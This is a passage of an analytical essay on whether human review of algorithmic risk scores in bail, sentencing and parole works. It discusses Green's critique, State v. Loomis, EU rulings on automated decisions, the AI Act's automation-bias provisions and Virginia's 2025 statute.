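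Huq's proposal would address some errors that reviewers almost never catch, such as a score based on data from a county with a different base rate. But calibration is measured across groups, so a well-calibrated tool can still give a defendant a score based on someone else's convictions. That defendant needs a person who can correct the record. A right to a well-calibrated tool and a right to human review therefore protect against different mistakes, and a court could recognise both.

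### Green's case against oversight rules

Human review might also make matters worse. Green, who ran several of the experiments described earlier with Chen, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2022) argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them.

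Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that predicts poorly. If the tool decided cases alone, its errors would be a strong reason to reject it. With a reviewer in place, the agency can answer every criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. If the reviewer cannot tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, the public gets a bad tool and a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who did not choose the tool and may have had two minutes to check the score.

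*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. Even a purely symbolic human role can make people more accepting of AI. If the same is true in courts, requiring human review could increase trust in risk scores without improving any decisions.

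However, Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Hotline workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, and commissioners in Dane County required cash bail unnecessarily less often than the tool alone would have. These reviewers had useful information that the tool lacked. Green's argument is stronger against rules that require human review regardless of what the reviewer knows or whether anyone has tested the arrangement.

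A reviewer can take the blame for a bad tool, but a judge can also use a score to share the blame for an unpopular release, as Judge Hall did. Which of these happens more often probably depends on whether the score agreed with the decision that went wrong.

Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools depends on what agencies would do without those rules. They might abandon the tools, or they might let the score decide, as Louisiana does when it excludes people from parole hearings. Green, who does not recommend removing the human, proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review that evidence, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

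This proposal works well for errors that an analyst can find only by studying many cases, such as a wrong base rate or a score that fails for one ethnic group. It would be harder to carry out in small counties, which may not have enough data to produce the evidence. A public vote could also approve a bad tool, especially if voters are mainly worried about crime.

### *State v. Loomis*

Courts have relied on human review in much the way Green criticises. The best-known American example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

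COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. When ruling out probation, the judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools" along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, he was judged by group data instead of as an individual, and the score took his sex into account.

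The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers behind the score, even though he could not see how the formula weighted them. It accepted sex as a factor because including it made the predictions more accurate.

The court agreed that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders and not "a particular high-risk individual". It noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest could get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. It also said that a sentence based mainly on the score would raise due process problems. But it decided that a score considered with other facts could make a sentence more individual. It expected judges to use their discretion, just as corrections staff were expected to override about 10% of scores.

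The court allowed the use of COMPAS at sentencing with these limits:

- a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be;
- the score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community;
- the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence;
- the report must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, that studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that such tools need regular updating.

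These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court treated the score as support for a decision that other facts justified. Almost any judge could make that claim, since a person with a high score usually has a long record. The judge may believe the claim and still be wrong, because experiments have found that people are poor at recognising how a score has affected them.

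The warnings are probably weak protection too. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, similar warnings did not change participants' bail decisions. And a judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool locally cannot validate it from the bench. A court could require that validation before allowing the score.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling still stands, but it binds only courts in Wisconsin.

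### European rulings on automated decisions

European law deals more directly with the possibility that a human merely approves a machine's recommendation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's rights. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having an employee sign each decision.

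In 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to answer the objection by pointing to a human check. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the test is whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise.

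This test depends on what reviewers do, so evidence about their behaviour could decide a case. A court applying it to bail would want to know how often a score changes decisions. Kentucky's recommendation changed about 22% of the decisions that would otherwise have been harsh, so it is hard to call it decisive. Louisiana's rule would easily fail the test, because a moderate score prevents the parole board from considering the person.

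The GDPR does not normally cover bail, sentencing or parole. A separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, governs personal data that authorities use to prosecute crimes and carry out sentences. Its Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law allows them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a loan, so it does not settle how much influence a score may have under that directive.

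The Court of Justice had already examined human review of security flags in its 2022 ruling *Ligue des droits humains*. EU countries collect airline passengers' booking data and automatically check it for possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review every match before the authorities act on it. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found at least five out of six matches to be wrong.

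The court allowed the system to continue under strict conditions. Countries must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking each match, and the reviewer's conclusion must take priority over the automated result. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because a reviewer might not be able to find out why such a system had flagged someone.

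These conditions require much more of the human check than *Loomis* does. The figures also show that reviewers cleared most of the people the system flagged, but not how many real suspects they cleared by mistake. Passenger reviewers may have an easier task than judges because some false matches come from mistaken identity, which a reviewer can check, while nobody can check in the same way whether a defendant will miss court next month.

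### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

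The ban does not cover tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling. The Act lists these tools as high-risk, so they remain legal but must meet extra requirements. A human assessment based on facts about the case can therefore help keep a tool out of the banned category, so the word "solely" matters as much here as in the GDPR. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a simple points table like the PSA's, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

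The European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias in its requirements for high-risk systems. A company must supply its system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, understand its limits and interpret its output correctly.

This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly beforehand. The rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

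Even then, it will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act explicitly places the duty on the company that provides the system. The company controls the screen design and the instructions, but a court or prison controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. The Act separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose competent, trained overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making overseers aware of automation bias, but the Act does not say so.

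Awareness is also a state of mind, so a company may try to meet its duty by adding a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require more, because Article 14 says that oversight must be effective. A regulator could then treat automation bias itself as evidence that the company had failed.

Automation bias would be difficult to prove. A single decision that matches a wrong score is not enough, because the reviewer may have reached it independently. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, and recreating one court's conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions or check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention. A record showing that an officer approved 40 scores in 20 minutes would be fairly persuasive evidence of this.

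An expert would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings have no independent standard for this, because the only way to test a legal decision is through another legal procedure. Bail decisions also have the selective labels problem, since courts can observe whether defendants reoffend or miss court dates on release only if they were released.

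The law may also target the less common mistake, which is relying too much on scores. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that companies may respond by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs. In the American courts that researchers have studied, judges already override scores often, and many of those overrides make predictions worse. The Act's warning could encourage more overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would let regulators address both too much reliance and too many overrides.

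### Virginia's 2025 statute

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible person to make all decisions about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and prohibits making any of them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The rule covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, so it almost certainly includes ordinary risk scores.

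An earlier version of the Virginia General Assembly's bill was stricter in one respect, because it said that a tool's recommendation could not be the sole basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with a recommendation to require human oversight, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The final law, which took effect on 1 July 2025, requires a human to decide but leaves out the words "sole basis".

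The statute might prevent Virginia from copying Louisiana's parole rule. It would change little in sentencing, where Virginia's judges were already rejecting more than half of the tool's recommendations for diversion. It does not require anyone to validate a tool, train reviewers or record overrides. Defendants can challenge a recommendation in any way the law already permits, but the statute gives them no new grounds. A judge who adopted every recommendation without opening the file would probably still comply.
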